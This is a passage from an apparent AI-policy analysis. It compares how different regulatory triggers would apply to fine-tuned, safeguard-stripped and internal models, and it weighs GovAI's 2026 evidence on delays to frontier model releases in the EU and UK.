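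| General duty to prevent harm | Depends on who has the duty | Depends on who has the duty | Depends on the definition of a frontier developer | Depends on the wording |

The triage supplier probably falls outside the test for modifiers because it did not mean to alter any safeguards. Earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards anyway, but the test requires intention, knowledge or another reason to suspect an unacceptable risk. A supplier that never checked its model's refusals would therefore have fewer duties than one that checked and found them weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same bad incentive in capability triggers. Requiring a short standard test after any fine-tuning for medical use would remove that incentive. A regulator could also count a large gain in medical ability as a warning sign under the third question, but that would bring in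 most useful medical fine-tuning.

For the stripped model, the result depends on what counts as rules covering the original. In the EU, every general-purpose model is subject to some rules, so a modifier who disables the safeguards of a 5 × 10^24 FLOP model might meet the first condition. Under the American state laws, a model below 10^26 operations is subject to none, so the modifier would have no duties. Williams and colleagues chose this condition to reinforce existing rules without extending them to new models. As a result, their test misses the strongest open-weight models, as the compute threshold does.

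Open weights make the capability trigger more promising, because a regulator can download a published model and run the tests itself, so the developer gains nothing by avoiding them. The regulator could also test versions with their safeguards removed, if it knew which of the many on sites such as Hugging Face to choose. However, the tests would come after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. Duties could still apply to the developer's next model, or to companies that host the published one.

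Whether a spending trigger covers the efficient model depends on who made it. OpenAI's o3-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan use as an example, was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding. A spending trigger would cover it because OpenAI made it, but would not cover a similar model from a small laboratory. Illinois bill SB 3261 repeats California's finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may need further legislation, but it leaves that legislation for later.

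Rules for uses can cover some internal models. If a developer used its model to trade on financial markets, financial regulators could act without knowing how it was trained. Research and programming are harder to cover because no existing regulator is responsible for them. A legislature could make AI research a regulated use, but it would have to exempt universities and small companies, probably based on their spending or compute.

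Inference duties may not cover the triage model, even though a hospital is a large and visible customer, because some hospitals will run the model on their own computers to protect sensitive patient records. Those hospitals would already have duties under health law, which help patients more than a cloud company's records of the hospitals' requests would.

The general duty is the hardest row to fill in. A duty on frontier developers would not cover the triage supplier, and New Jersey's bill would cover it only if its product conversed with people. Even then, the duty protects a "user", and the patient might not count as one if a nurse typed the questions. New Jersey's definition would cover someone who offered the stripped model as a chatbot, but perhaps not someone who published only its parameters. Auditors with power to test a company's "products" might have no right to examine the internal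 model, because the company does not sell it, although the final wording of a law could easily include it.

### Evidence on cost from delayed releases

Opponents of new duties often argue that companies will respond by withholding their models. The best available evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Williams and colleagues also worked. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares release dates with those in the United States and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

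Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the United Kingdom (about 26). These add up to roughly the study's total of 68 cases, so the total probably counts a model delayed in both places twice. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a compute shortage or a product that wasn't ready. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

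The rules responsible for the delays were mostly about data protection, especially the use of personal data in training, not compute. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act alongside data protection among the reasons companies commonly cite, but the study's findings support only data protection as a cause. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports this distinction accurately.

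This is some evidence against the idea that only rules for models keep products out of a market, because data-protection law applies to any company that handles personal data, whatever its model's training compute. The evidence about the AI Act itself is weak, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. The study therefore can't show what enforcement since August 2026 has done, let alone what a spending trigger or a duty of care would do.

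The study has other limits. It relied on public explanations, and a company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to blame the law for a delay. The headline percentages combine short delays with models that never arrived. The four companies are all large and American, so the figures do not cover European or Chinese developers, or the thousands of modifiers that direct regulation would affect. The study also did not set out to measure any harm that the rules prevented.

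The delays mattered less for the strongest models. The United Kingdom never had to wait for the model that led Epoch AI's index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there had access from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached either market late. Some models went only to selected organisations, and GovAI suggests that American national-security restrictions may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

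Smith uses the 7% and 11% figures to argue against the British clause on AI agents. They are poor evidence because the clause concerns incidents in essential services, while the delays came mainly from data protection. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, makes a better argument for caution. It warns that companies may leave the UK market if the country imposes requirements they do not already meet elsewhere, and it recommends aligning British rules with those of the EU and existing international commitments. By that standard, published safety frameworks and incident reports would be the easiest duties for the largest developers to accept, since California already requires them. Compulsory monitoring of inference would be among the hardest, because none of the three frameworks that Ansari compared attaches any duty to it.
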